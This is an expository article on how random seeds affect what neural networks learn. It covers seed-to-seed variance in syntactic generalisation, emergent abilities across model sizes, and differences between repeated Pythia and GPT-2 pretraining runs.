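Qin and colleagues call exposure to centre-embedded sentences "essential" for the hierarchical rule. Their result is strong evidence that networks rarely learn the rule without such sentences, but not that they never do. If each run had a one-in-twenty chance of learning it, there would still be about an 8 per cent chance that none of 50 runs did. The evidence is also limited to this architecture, these settings and 300,000 steps of training.

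### Unfamiliar sentences or the wrong rule?

McCoy, Frank and Linzen included the copying task so that networks would be trained on subjects with relative clauses before the test. Removing the centre-embedded sentences from that task means that the test uses a kind of sentence the networks have never seen, and they may fail for that reason alone.

In an appendix, Qin and colleagues report that networks trained with only right-branching copies scored about 25 per cent on the out-of-distribution questions. A network that consistently followed the linear rule would score 0, and one that guessed randomly among the four auxiliaries ("do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't") would score 25. These networks had therefore apparently learned neither the linear rule nor the grammatical one.

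When centre-embedded sentences made up 1 per cent of the copies, or 500 out of 50,000, the networks consistently scored 0 per cent, applying the linear rule to the test sentences. Comparing this condition with the one in which all copies were centre-embedded gives better evidence about what determines the rule, because the networks in both conditions had seen the type of sentence used in the test.

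A second task, tense inflection, makes unfamiliarity a still less likely explanation. The network changes a past-tense sentence to the present, so "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" should end in "smiles". The linear rule makes the verb agree with the nearest noun and gives "smile". In training, the two nouns are always both singular or both plural, so both rules work for right-branching and centre-embedded sentences alike. (Qin and colleagues count the zebra sentence as right-branching.)

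Qin and colleagues varied the share of centre-embedded training sentences from 5 to 95 per cent while keeping the total number of sentences fixed. At 5 per cent, most seeds did worse than chance on right-branching test sentences. At 50 per cent, most seeds succeeded on both types. Greater familiarity with right-branching sentences cannot explain this improvement, because the networks saw fewer of them in training.

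### Runs that never settle

Qin and colleagues also trained networks on mixtures of right-branching and centre-embedded copies. In-distribution accuracy was stable throughout training, but out-of-distribution accuracy in some runs kept swinging up and down. To measure this, they tested each network every 2,000 steps and computed the total variation:

TV = (1/|*T*|) Σ |Acc*ₜ* − Acc*ₜ*₋₁|

Here Acc*ₜ* is the out-of-distribution accuracy at checkpoint *t*, and |*T*| is the number of checkpoints. Total variation is the average change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next. Training for 300,000 steps gives about 150 checkpoints. A run that rises once from 0 to 100 per cent and stays there has a total variation of about 0.7 percentage points, while one that alternates between 20 and 80 per cent has a total variation of 60.

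In all five mixtures that Qin and colleagues tested this way, runs with low total variation ended near either 0 or 100 per cent. When 10 per cent of the copies were right-branching, some stable runs ended near 0 and others near 100, so networks trained on the same data settled on different rules. Runs with higher total variation tended to end between the two extremes. Qin and colleagues note that the outcomes are clearly bimodal only when they exclude the unstable runs.

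The final score of an unstable run depends partly on when training stops. Two such runs may differ at step 300,000 only because one score is temporarily high and the other temporarily low. In that case, part of the spread between seeds comes from variation over time within each run. Testing several late checkpoints of every run would separate this variation from lasting differences between seeds.

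The diversity of the training sentences matters as well as their type. Qin and colleagues define diversity as the number of distinct syntax trees, or grammatical structures, among the sentences the network learns to copy. "My unicorn entertains her tyrannosaurus" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have different words but the same tree. Every training set in this experiment had 50,000 centre-embedded sentences to copy, and only the number of trees changed.

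With very few trees, training was stable but the networks did not learn a general rule. Networks trained on only one tree applied the hierarchical rule to test sentences with the same or a similar structure, and guessed at random on very different ones. With many trees, most runs learned the hierarchical rule. At intermediate numbers of trees, out-of-distribution accuracy was unstable and differed between seeds. Stable training therefore does not necessarily mean that a network has learned a rule, since training is also stable when a network memorises a few structures.

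### The spread depends on the data

These experiments undermine the practice of measuring seed-to-seed variability once, under a standard condition, and using it as the error bar for every other condition. When Qin and colleagues changed only the number of trees, the runs went from stable to erratic and back to stable, so the variability itself depended on the data.

For an outcome that is all or nothing, this follows from simple arithmetic. If a share *π* of runs scores 100 per cent and the rest score 0, the standard deviation over runs is

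100 × √(*π*(1 − *π*)) percentage points.

The spread between runs is zero when every run fails, 30 points when one run in ten succeeds, and 50 points when half do. Any change to training that raises the probability of success from near zero towards one half must also increase the spread.

A researcher has to train several networks on each mixture of training sentences to find out how much the seed matters for that mixture. With 99 per cent right-branching copies, runs consistently score 0 per cent, so the seed appears to make no difference. But on a mixture that leads half of all runs to each rule, a single network could score either 0 or 100 per cent, depending on its seed.

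### Competition between rules

Qin and colleagues attribute the instability to competition between different ways of doing the task that the data support. In their account, a network switches between them during training until it settles on one. Accuracy alone is indirect evidence for this, because different computations inside the network could produce the same score of 50 per cent.

Ahuja and colleagues pruned a partly trained transformer by switching off some of its 48 attention heads without changing any weights. The full network answered 30 per cent of the out-of-distribution questions correctly. One selection of heads raised this to 100 per cent, and another lowered it to 0 while keeping in-distribution accuracy at 100 per cent. The network therefore contained subnetworks for both rules. The same pruning methods failed on networks with random weights, so pruning alone did not create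 the rules.

Ahuja and colleagues then added 10,000 examples that only the hierarchical rule fits. The network now generalised perfectly after a few thousand steps, without large swings. They tried 128 combinations of pruning settings and could not find a linear subnetwork. If the two rules compete because both fit the training data, the competition should end when only one fits, as it did here.

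Other results are harder to reconcile with this account. In networks with one attention head per layer, pruning generally found neither subnetwork, yet these networks averaged about 70 per cent on the out-of-distribution questions, more than those with four heads. Perhaps a layer's only head serves both rules and pruning cannot separate them, but Ahuja and colleagues do not settle the question. In larger networks, both subnetworks remained through most of training, even while the networks' behaviour became more hierarchical. Their coexistence alone therefore can't explain why one seed settles and another does not.

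The account is also flexible about what counts as competition. When runs were unstable even though all the sentences for copying favoured the hierarchical rule, Qin and colleagues attributed this to competition between the rule and memorisation. They may be right, but if every unstable run is taken as evidence of some competitor, no unstable run can count against the theory. A fairer test would identify the competing subnetworks first and then predict which runs will swing. The theory would be in doubt if runs swung just as much with only one subnetwork present, or if many runs on diverse mixed data settled steadily at 50 per cent.

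The direction of causation is also unclear. Qin and colleagues write that committing to a rule stabilises training, but they observed only that stability and commitment are correlated. Some seeds might make training more stable for another reason, and that stability might then allow the network to commit to a rule.

### The same study with three seeds

If Qin and colleagues had trained only three networks per condition, they would probably still have found that centre-embedded sentences help. Suppose 80 per cent of runs with such sentences learn the hierarchical rule. The chance that all three networks learn it would then be 51 per cent, and the chance that exactly two do would be 38 per cent. In the first case, a paper could report that centre embedding always produces the rule. In the second, it could report an average of 67 per cent, which readers might take to mean that each network had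 partly learned the rule. Three failures without centre-embedded sentences would not rule out a success probability as high as 63 per cent.

On the mixed data, three seeds could have supported opposite conclusions. If half of all runs follow each rule, three runs will agree a quarter of the time, and they are equally likely to agree on the hierarchical rule or the linear one. A researcher could therefore report three consistent runs as support for either rule. Comparing two mixtures would be just as risky. Even if both had a success probability of one half, their three-run averages would differ by at least 67 percentage points about 22 per cent of the time.

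Current work on the same task still uses few seeds. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) gave transformers a stack, a form of memory suited to nested clauses, and trained five networks of each design. Their best design assigned an average probability of 32 per cent to the complete correct question, where earlier work typically scored 0. They also plot standard deviations, which help to show whether that average came from five similar networks or from one or two very good ones.

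### How far the result extends

The networks in these experiments are tiny by current standards. Qin and colleagues' transformers have about 18 million parameters and a vocabulary of 72 words, and a simple grammar generates all the sentences. Real text contains many other clues to sentence structure, so removing centre-embedded sentences from it might matter less. DuSell and Cotterell list pretraining on large bodies of text among the conditions under which earlier researchers found hierarchical generalisation.

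Researchers usually judge whether a network has learned the rule by only the first word of the question, because networks often make unrelated mistakes later in the sentence. A network can therefore choose the right auxiliary every time and still get the rest of the question wrong. In the 2018 experiments by McCoy, Frank and Linzen, even the architecture that did best on complete questions got only about 13 per cent of them exactly right.

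*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) applies the same kind of ablation to language models that learn a first language and then a second. The researchers remove sentences whose clauses are too deeply embedded from the first-language training text, along with other sentences that could reveal the hierarchical rule for subject-verb agreement. It is harder to be sure that such a filter removes every useful clue from a larger and more varied corpus. Even if it does, we cannot infer how much the new models would vary between seeds from the 50 seeds trained on Qin and colleagues' small grammar, because this variation can change with the data.

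## When a skill appears in only some runs

Researchers also use a network's size to explain what it learns. If a small language model fails at a task and a larger one trained in the same way succeeds, the extra size seems to have made the difference. Most such comparisons include only one run at each size.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chi and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) replied that these abilities seem to appear suddenly because researchers chose discontinuous or nonlinear metrics.

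Zhao and colleagues, whose experiments included 80 seeds of the grammar task, proposed a third explanation, that the probability of a run learning the skill changes gradually with model size. On this account, a jump appears when a researcher happens to get a failing run at one size and a successful run at the next.

### Counting and addition

Zhao and colleagues tested this on two tasks that small transformers can learn from scratch. In the counting task, the network is given two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and must write out 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. The training sequences had at most 30 numbers, and the test sequences had 60. In the addition task, the network writes the last digit of the answer first, so for 34 + 28 it writes 2 and then 6. Labels on the digits help it match those in the same column. The training numbers had up to 35 digits, and the test numbers had 40. An answer counted as correct only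 if every part was right.

The researchers trained 250 seeds of each network size for counting and 200 for addition. They increased size in two ways, by adding layers (depth) and by adding attention heads to each layer (width). They then plotted accuracy against size for each seed number and computed two scores for every curve. Let *d* stand for the changes in accuracy from one size to the next, and *I* for the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy, with a minus sign if the highest came first. Then

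linearity = *I*/√(mean of *d*²) and breakthroughness = *I*/√(median of *d*²).

A curve that climbs from 0 to 90 per cent in five equal steps has a linearity of 5 and a breakthroughness of 5. A curve that goes 0, 1, 2, 88, 89, 90 has a linearity of 2.3. Its breakthroughness is 90, because its typical step is 1 point and its total rise is 90 points.

On the counting task, seed 93 had the most abrupt curve and seed 205 the most linear, although the data and settings were the same. A researcher who had run only one of these seeds would have reported an emergent ability from seed 93 or steady improvement from seed 205.

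Zhao and colleagues point out in a footnote that a seed's starting weights at one network size have no meaningful relation to its starting weights at another. Each curve is a series of separate draws, one per size, that happen to share a seed number, so there is no reason to think that seed 93 itself makes networks improve suddenly.

### Why the most common outcome jumps

At many network sizes, the accuracies were bimodal, with one cluster of runs near the bottom and another near the top. To see how this affects a plot of accuracy against size, suppose that every failing run scores 0 and that successful runs improve slowly as networks grow.

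| Size | Success probability | Average of successful runs | Average of all runs | Most common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 8% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 84% | 25% | 0% |
| 3 | 45% | 88% | 40% | 0% |
| 4 | 55% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 75% | 92% | 69% | 92% |
| 6 | 90% | 94% | 85% | 94% |

Between sizes 3 and 4, the success probability and the average of all runs both rise by ten points. The most common outcome, or mode, rises by 90 points, but only because success becomes more likely than failure at size 4.

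Suppose a researcher trains one network of each size. About 42 per cent of the time, the results will show a single clean jump, with failures up to some size and successes above it. The jump could fall between any two neighbouring sizes, and falls between sizes 3 and 4 in only 13 per cent of all cases. More than half the time, a larger network will fail where a smaller one succeeded. All six networks will succeed about once in 200 attempts, which gives a smooth curve from 80 to 94 per cent. With 250 seeds to choose from, a researcher would probably find at least one such curve and many abrupt ones.

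The addition results followed this pattern. The mode rose sharply at one size, while the average accuracy and the share of runs above 20 per cent changed more gradually, apart from one step discussed below.

Which summary to use depends on the question. The mode is the best guess about a single run, such as a company's next model if it will train only one. The average is useful for comparing sizes, but not for describing bimodal runs. Reporting both the success probability and the average of successful runs shows how size affects each. This requires a cutoff for success, which Zhao and colleagues set at 20 per cent for addition and 50 per cent for counting. The exact cutoff matters little if few runs fall between the clusters.

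If this explanation is right, a plot that pools many separately trained models should look smoother than one with a single model per size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an analysis of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues described. This result fits the explanation but is only a weak test of it, because the pooled models also differed in data and architecture, which could blur a real threshold.

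### The smallest networks that succeed

Network size did have one abrupt effect. On addition, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers in networks with eight heads per layer, and at two heads per layer in networks with six layers. Below those sizes, the runs formed a single cluster of failures.

To locate the change, Zhao and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between the scores of the runs at each size and those of the largest network. This is how far one set of scores would have to move, on average, to match the other. The distance fell sharply as soon as the second cluster appeared, before the mode jumped, and then shrank more gradually. They take the sharp fall to mark the minimum capacity the task requires.

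This part of the original claim about emergence therefore still holds, but researchers who train only one network at each size would tend to overestimate the threshold. Just above the minimum size, most runs may still fail to learn the skill, and a researcher who trained one of those would conclude that the network was too small.

The minimum is an estimate, because even with no successes in 200 runs, the probability of success could be as high as about 1.5 per cent. The case for a real limit is stronger on the counting task. One-layer networks were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but every seed failed at length 60 at each of several widths, which is hard to attribute to chance.

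### Restarting the top of a language model

Training a language model from scratch hundreds of times would take far too much compute, so Zhao and colleagues retrained existing models instead. They took two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of English news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, using 80 different reinitializations for each mixture.

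| Model | Share of MMLU questions in the training text | Accuracy on the MMLU test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Near 0 in most runs |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | Two clusters, one near 0 and one at 25% or higher |
| 0.5 billion | More than 20% | Above 25% in every run |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | Above 25% in every run |

Random guessing among four options would score 25 per cent, but the models in the low cluster scored near 0 because they did not answer with one of the options. The clusters differed mainly in whether the models could follow the multiple-choice format, and only secondarily in how well they knew the subjects. The intact 0.5-billion-parameter model already scored 39.5 per cent, and the extra training did not fully restore what the random weights had destroyed.

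The larger models' success could be partly due to longer training, which complicates the comparison between the two sizes. In the paper's first version, *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, which used 20 reinitializations per mixture, the smaller models went through the data twice and the larger ones five times, so that both would converge.

The two versions also differ on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the first, its accuracy rose gradually, with no clear clusters, as the share of MMLU questions increased from 0.01 to 0.5 per cent. With 20 seeds per mixture, the revised version finds two clusters for this model too, at smaller shares of MMLU than for the 0.5-billion model. The larger model therefore shows no clusters at 10 per cent only because that is well above the share at which it becomes reliable.

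Reinitializing the top layers resembles using a new pretraining seed because some of the weights start at random values and have to be trained from there. But every run inherits the same lower layers, which hold most of what the model learned from its original text. The experiment therefore cannot detect how those layers might have differed after another pretraining run. The results from Yang and Park's networks and the MultiBERTs suggest that such differences can matter.

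The substitute could also exaggerate the variation. It attaches a random output layer to a finished network and gives the network a short time to recover. Ordinary pretraining never does this, and it may cause some of the failures. The experiment is good evidence that copies of one language model trained on identical data can end up in two clusters, but much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in pretraining from scratch, which Zhao and colleagues ask to be tested.

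### Could the scoring create the clusters?

The objection that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo raised against jumps between model sizes also applies to clusters of seeds. If a network gets each digit of a 40-digit answer wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability (1 − *e*)⁴⁰. An error rate of 5 per cent per digit gives an accuracy of 13 per cent on whole answers, and 0.1 per cent gives 96 per cent.

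Suppose the error rates of many seeds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from one in two to one in 10,000, with no clusters. When the runs are scored on whole answers, about 26 per cent will score below 10 per cent, 38 per cent will score above 90 per cent, and the rest will be spread thinly in between. All-or-nothing scoring can therefore make a continuous range of networks look bimodal.

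Zhao and colleagues replied by scoring the same runs with measures that have no cutoff. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, the unit of text it predicts at each step. In the first measure, they find the correct token to which the network gave the lowest probability in each test sequence, and average that probability over the sequences. Their later measure uses the loss on the worst token instead:

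error = average over sequences of max*ₜ* (−ln *p*ₜ),

where *p*ₜ is the probability of the correct token at position *t*. A token to which the network gives a probability of one half contributes a loss of 0.69, and one at 1 per cent contributes 4.6. The runs often still formed two clusters.

They also report a dip test, which measures how far a set of scores departs from the closest distribution with a single peak. The p-value was below 0.001, so a single peak describes the scores poorly. The test doesn't measure how far apart the peaks are, and with hundreds of runs even a shallow dip between them can be significant. The result is also relevant to the objection only if the scores are continuous, because accuracies split in two by a cutoff would also give a low p-value.

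The reply succeeds against the simplest form of the objection, that the clusters would vanish without a cutoff. It is weaker against a more careful form, because scoring each sequence by its worst token is still partly all-or-nothing. A network that is badly wrong about one digit in every answer scores about as poorly as one that is badly wrong about every digit. The average loss over all the tokens would have been a harder test.

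The MMLU results help here because each question needs only a short answer. The clusters persisted when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. A cutoff would treat all the poorly performing runs alike, but continuous scores sometimes even revealed clusters among them that accuracy had hidden, as *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* notes.

Jumps in performance between model sizes had already held up under a similar check. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models throughout pretraining on MMLU and C-Eval, both multiple-choice tests. Performance began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This was true for accuracy, the probability of the correct choice, and the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

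The training loss of Zhao and colleagues' runs, by contrast, had a single peak, so the failing runs were not simply networks that had trained badly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out a model in which both facts can hold. A network learns separate skills, and its loss is roughly the sum of how often each skill it lacks is needed:

loss ≈ Σ *p*ᵢ over the skills not yet learned,

where *p*ᵢ is the frequency of skill *i*. If only one prediction in 10,000 needs a skill, acquiring it hardly changes the total. Two runs can then have nearly the same loss although only one of them has the skill.

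### Evidence from separate pretraining runs

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated part of this work on language models pretrained from different seeds. They studied ten runs at each of five sizes of EleutherAI's Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model sees a string of numbers, then the same string without its last token, and has to supply the missing token.

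Some of the small models never learned to do this, but all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Runs learned the skill at different times, with larger models learning it earlier on average. This supports the claim that larger models are more likely to succeed, this time without reinitialized layers. Ten runs per size are too few to rule out occasional failures.

Within each run, the probability that the model assigned to the correct token stayed very low for most of training, then rose steeply between two saved checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart. This measure is continuous and covers a single token, so it avoids both the cutoff and the problem of the worst token.

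Baherwani and colleagues attribute the change to attention heads learning which tokens to attend to, such as the token that followed the same number earlier in the string. They tested this by imposing the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the change on the checkpoint just before it, which recovered most of the missing performance. The heads were selected for having a large effect on the same prompt, which makes recovery more likely, but the intervention shows that the rest of the network already had most of what the skill required.

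If a run acquires the skill at a random step *τ* and training stops at step *T*, the success probability is the probability that *τ* ≤ *T*. Pythia's training lasts 143,000 steps. If arrival times followed an exponential distribution with an average of 200,000 steps, 51 per cent of runs would succeed in that time. If a larger model halved the average, 76 per cent would. A small model that failed might then have succeeded with longer training, so failures blamed on size would be partly due to stopping too early.

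The study's main limitation is that it defines each skill by a single prompt. The researchers chose this definition because models learned to solve different prompts for the same task at different times. All ten models of the largest size solved the single copying prompt, but only seven solved every prompt when the researchers tried several. The success probability at that size therefore depends on how many prompts a model must solve. The tasks are also simple, and all the models have fewer than a billion parameters.

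Models can also lose a skill after learning it. Baherwani and colleagues found no reversals in their tasks, but *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models switched back and forth between ways of generalising during a single pretraining run. The switching still appeared when the researchers measured probabilities instead of right and wrong answers, while scores on ten common datasets remained stable. For tasks like these, as for the unstable runs in the grammar experiments, whether a run counts as a success depends partly on which checkpoint the researcher tests.

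Clusters have also appeared in distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) used three to six seeds per condition. In one condition with three seeds, the standard deviation was 48.7 points because one run collapsed to 0.9 per cent. The paper concludes that its results establish the clusters but not the rate of collapse, which is about as much as so few seeds can support.

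### What size explains

When runs are bimodal, the evidence can support the claim that size changes the probability of acquiring a skill. Saying that the larger network has the skill "because it is larger" suggests that the smaller one could not have acquired it. Suppose that 30 per cent of small networks and 70 per cent of large ones acquire a skill. Size then has a strong effect, but if a researcher trains one network of each size, only the large one will have the skill 49 per cent of the time. Both or neither will have it 42 per cent of the time, and only the small one will have it the remaining 9 per cent.

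The stronger claim, that the skill requires a network of a certain size, is sometimes true, as the one-layer counting networks suggest. Supporting it takes many failed runs with networks below that size, because successes with larger networks do not show that a smaller one would have failed.

Increasing a network's size can also make success less likely while improving the runs that do succeed. When Zhao and colleagues widened their four-layer counting networks, average accuracy fell over a range of widths before rising again. Over that range, fewer runs succeeded, but the successful ones became more accurate as width increased. Reporting only the average would hide this improvement and make the extra width look purely harmful.

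## How much repeated pretraining runs of language models differ

Zhao and colleagues called for tests of how often runs split into clusters when language models are pretrained from scratch. Researchers also need repeated runs as a baseline for explaining what any language model learned in pretraining, but few groups can afford them.

In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues retrained five of EleutherAI's Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, nine times each. Baherwani and colleagues used these runs together with the originals, which gave them ten seeds per size. Each run took 143,000 steps through the Pile, a 300-billion-token collection of English documents. A new seed changed the initial weights and the data order. It also changed which texts shared a training sequence, because the software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences.

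On the four tests where models of every size beat random guessing, accuracy was similar across seeds, except for two runs at 410 million parameters. Small classifiers that read grammatical and semantic information from the models' internal activity also performed about equally well across seeds. The paper concludes that language modelling is largely stable.

Runs with similar scores can still answer different questions correctly. To measure this, van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of seed 0, using Cohen's kappa:

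*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures how often two runs give the same answer, corrected for chance. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. On typical tests, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around training step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If a test has four options and the models choose each equally often, chance agreement is 25 per cent, and two runs of the same recipe with a kappa of 0.5 give different answers to 37.5 per cent of the questions. The researchers suspect that all the models began by choosing the same wrong answers, so the early peak probably doesn't reflect shared skill.

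Some runs are better than others across several tests, so the small differences in accuracy are not just test-set noise. For each model size, the researchers rescaled the scores on each of the four tests to have a standard deviation of 1 across seeds, then averaged each run's four scores. If the average correlation between tests is *r*, the variance of these averages is (1 + 3*r*)/4, which is 0.25 when the tests are uncorrelated. The published variances range from 0.58 to 0.98, which implies average correlations of 0.44 to 0.97.

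Scores on gender-bias tests varied more. The researchers suggest that the tests are unreliable, rather than that the models differ in bias, but they did not separate the two explanations. The MultiBERTs are a reason to be cautious about the first explanation, because their bias scores differed by more than the choice of classifiers and test items could explain.

### Similar scores, different predictions

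Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the same models by the probabilities they give to every possible next token. For two models with probabilities *p* and *q*, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*s*) log(*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens *s*. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions. The researchers averaged it over pairs of runs, using five seeds per size and 4,662 tokens of held-out text. The average went through four phases.

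| Training steps | Divergence between seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Very little; all tokens remain about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | How common each token is, regardless of context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | To use the context |
| From 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models, levels off in the smallest | To continue patterns from earlier in the text |

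Repeated runs of the smallest models were about as different from each other at the end of training as at the start. Runs of the larger models became more alike in the last phase of training, and did so faster the larger the model was.

All the models kept improving during the third phase, even as their predictions diverged. This is possible because models can give more probability to the correct token while dividing the rest differently. Suppose there are four possible tokens and A is correct. Two models start by giving each token a probability of 25 per cent. Later, both give A 45 per cent, but the first gives 35 per cent to B and the second gives 35 per cent to C, with 10 per cent for each remaining token. Each model's loss on this token has fallen from 1.39 to 0.80, and both now choose A. The KL divergence between them has risen from 0 to 0.31, although their accuracy and loss are the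 same.

The two papers are therefore compatible. Van der Wal and colleagues call training dynamics "highly consistent" mainly because scores and other summaries follow similar paths, while Fehlauer and colleagues compare whole distributions. The two sets of results also partly agree, since kappa fell after the early steps too.

Fehlauer and colleagues point out that correlation-based measures can show either less or more similarity between models than KL divergence does. Two untrained models give nearly uniform predictions, so their divergence is small, but their small deviations from uniformity are random and hardly correlate. Two models that have learned only how common each token is, one more confident than the other, give different probabilities that correlate almost perfectly. A study that compares retrained models therefore needs to measure variation between seeds with the same measure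 it uses for the effect it reports. For example, stable accuracy across seeds would not show that the treatment caused a change in next-token probabilities.

The baseline also depends on word frequency and part of speech. Runs agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as determiners and pronouns, but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, runs differed more at the end of training than at the start. An average over ordinary text could therefore understate the variation between seeds in an experiment on, for example, what a model learned about an obscure person.

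### Initial weights and data order

The Pythia seeds changed the initial weights and the data together. In the 300-million-parameter models of *Pre-training under infinite compute*, varying both gave a standard deviation in loss of 0.0082, hardly more than either source alone. If the two sources contributed separately, their variances would add up, and the figure would be

√(0.0076² + 0.0072²) ≈ 0.0105.

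One explanation for the lower figure is that the two sources interact, so a set of initial weights may do well with one data order and badly with another. Let *W* be the variance due to the weights after averaging over all data orders, *O* the variance due to the order after averaging over all initial weights, and *I* the variance that depends on the combination. Varying both sources gives a total of *W* + *O* + *I*. An experiment that varies only the weights measures *W* + *I* on average, and one that varies only the order measures *O* + *I*, so adding the two results counts *I* twice.

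If the published figures are taken at face value, *I* is about 63 per cent of the total, *W* 23 per cent and *O* 14 per cent. Most of the variation between runs would then come from the particular combination of weights and data order. This would fit Yang and Park's finding that a successful run's weights did not reliably work with another run's data order, nor its data order with another run's weights.

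The percentages are only illustrative, because each standard deviation comes from five runs. With so few runs, the 95 per cent interval for a standard deviation extends from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so even 0.0105 is well within the range for the combined figure. Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers, with 100 runs per source, are better evidence that the sources' contributions to the variance aren't additive. If they were, the combined standard deviation would have been 0.40 points instead of 0.26.

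*Pre-training under infinite compute* also has evidence that runs with a spread of only 0.008 in loss make different predictions. The researchers combined independently trained models by averaging their logits, which would achieve nothing if the models all made the same predictions. Three 300-million-parameter models together reached a lower loss than 3.43, the researchers' estimate for a single model of unlimited size trained on the same data with their best settings. Changing only the initial weights or only the data order gave most of this benefit, so either change alone makes the models' predictions differ enough for averaging to help.

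### Runs that fail

Some repeated runs end up clearly worse than the rest. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture eight times, changing only the initial weights and data order. Five runs converged to similar results and three did not. In the table, perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The legibility score measures how well a hidden unit's weights identify the inputs that activate it.

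| Runs | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five converged runs | 19.0 to 19.7 | 24.8 to 27.4% | 33.6 to 38.4 |
| Seed 6 | 21.6 | 20.9% | 48.7 |
| Seed 7 | 24.4 | 21.4% | 40.7 |
| Seed 8 | 39.5 | 15.2% | 49.2 |

All three failed models looked more legible than the successful ones. Someone comparing a failed run with a successful one could therefore conclude that a change to training had made the network easier to interpret, when the network had just trained badly. Oskin excluded the failed models based on quality alone, before computing any legibility scores, and published the results for all eight models.

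The two exceptions among the Pythia models, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, had sudden spikes in training loss and drops in accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised the weights at each checkpoint with 14 statistics, then used a hidden Markov model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Stable runs moved through the states in order. The two outliers entered one state too early and later returned to an earlier one. They began to deviate long before their scores dropped, but this is of little use as a warning because the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably.

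They had identified these outliers by looking for runs whose test scores were more than two standard deviations from the mean. This works when failures are rare, but several failures can inflate the standard deviation so much that the rule misses some of them. Applied to the perplexities of Oskin's eight runs, the rule would flag only seed 8. Seed 7 is about 0.2 standard deviations from the mean, and seed 6 is better than average. Comparing each run with the median would make all three easier to detect.

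Whether the baseline should include failed runs depends on the claim. It should include them if the claim is about what happens when someone follows the training recipe, because failure is one possible outcome. If the researchers would always discard a failed run and start again, a baseline of converged runs is reasonable, provided that they set the criterion for failure in advance, apply it to both conditions and report how many runs they discarded. Otherwise they could remove inconvenient results, or miss a treatment whose main effect is to make training fail more often.

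Reporting the failure rate and the spread of the other runs separately is more informative than combining them. The standard deviation of perplexity is 0.27 for Oskin's five converged runs and 7.1 for all eight, and the second figure describes neither the converged runs nor the failed ones. The failure rate is uncertain, since three failures in eight are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 9 to 76 per cent. If the true rate were three in eight and a researcher trained one run in each of two identical conditions, exactly one of them would fail 47 per cent of the time. A perplexity of 39.5 might look suspicious, but without other seeds for comparison, the researcher could easily attribute a perplexity of 21.6 to the treatment.

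### Whether the same attention heads appear

Runs with similar behaviour may also differ in where they carry out a computation. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for attention heads that help a model work out the meaning of an ambiguous word. In "marinated lamb", for example, such a head should attend from "lamb" to "marinated". They followed the nine additional seeds of the 14-million-parameter Pythia through all their checkpoints.

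In every run, this kind of attention increased most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when the model's ability to distinguish meanings also changed sharply. But the head that attended most strongly to the disambiguating word was in the third layer in about half the runs and in the fourth layer in the others.

The difference in layer matters more than a difference in head number would. Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, because swapping two heads along with all their weights doesn't change the network's output. Layers have a fixed order, and each uses the output of the one before. A researcher with one run per condition could easily mistake the difference in layer for an effect of a change in the data.

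The saved checkpoints in this period are 1,000 steps apart, so they show the shared timing only approximately. In every run, the learning rate rises at the start of training and peaks around step 2,000, and the seeds might not share the same timing under another schedule. Rivière and Trott confirmed that disabling the heads harmed performance in the original model, but for the other seeds their only evidence is the attention pattern.

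Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, found a similar mixture of regularity and variation in four runs of a 3-million-parameter model. They estimated how each of the model's 16 attention heads affects the prediction of a token in context from how small changes to the head's weights affect both that prediction and the overall loss. This gave 16 numbers per token, which they reduced to a map where nearby points represent tokens whose predictions the heads affect similarly.

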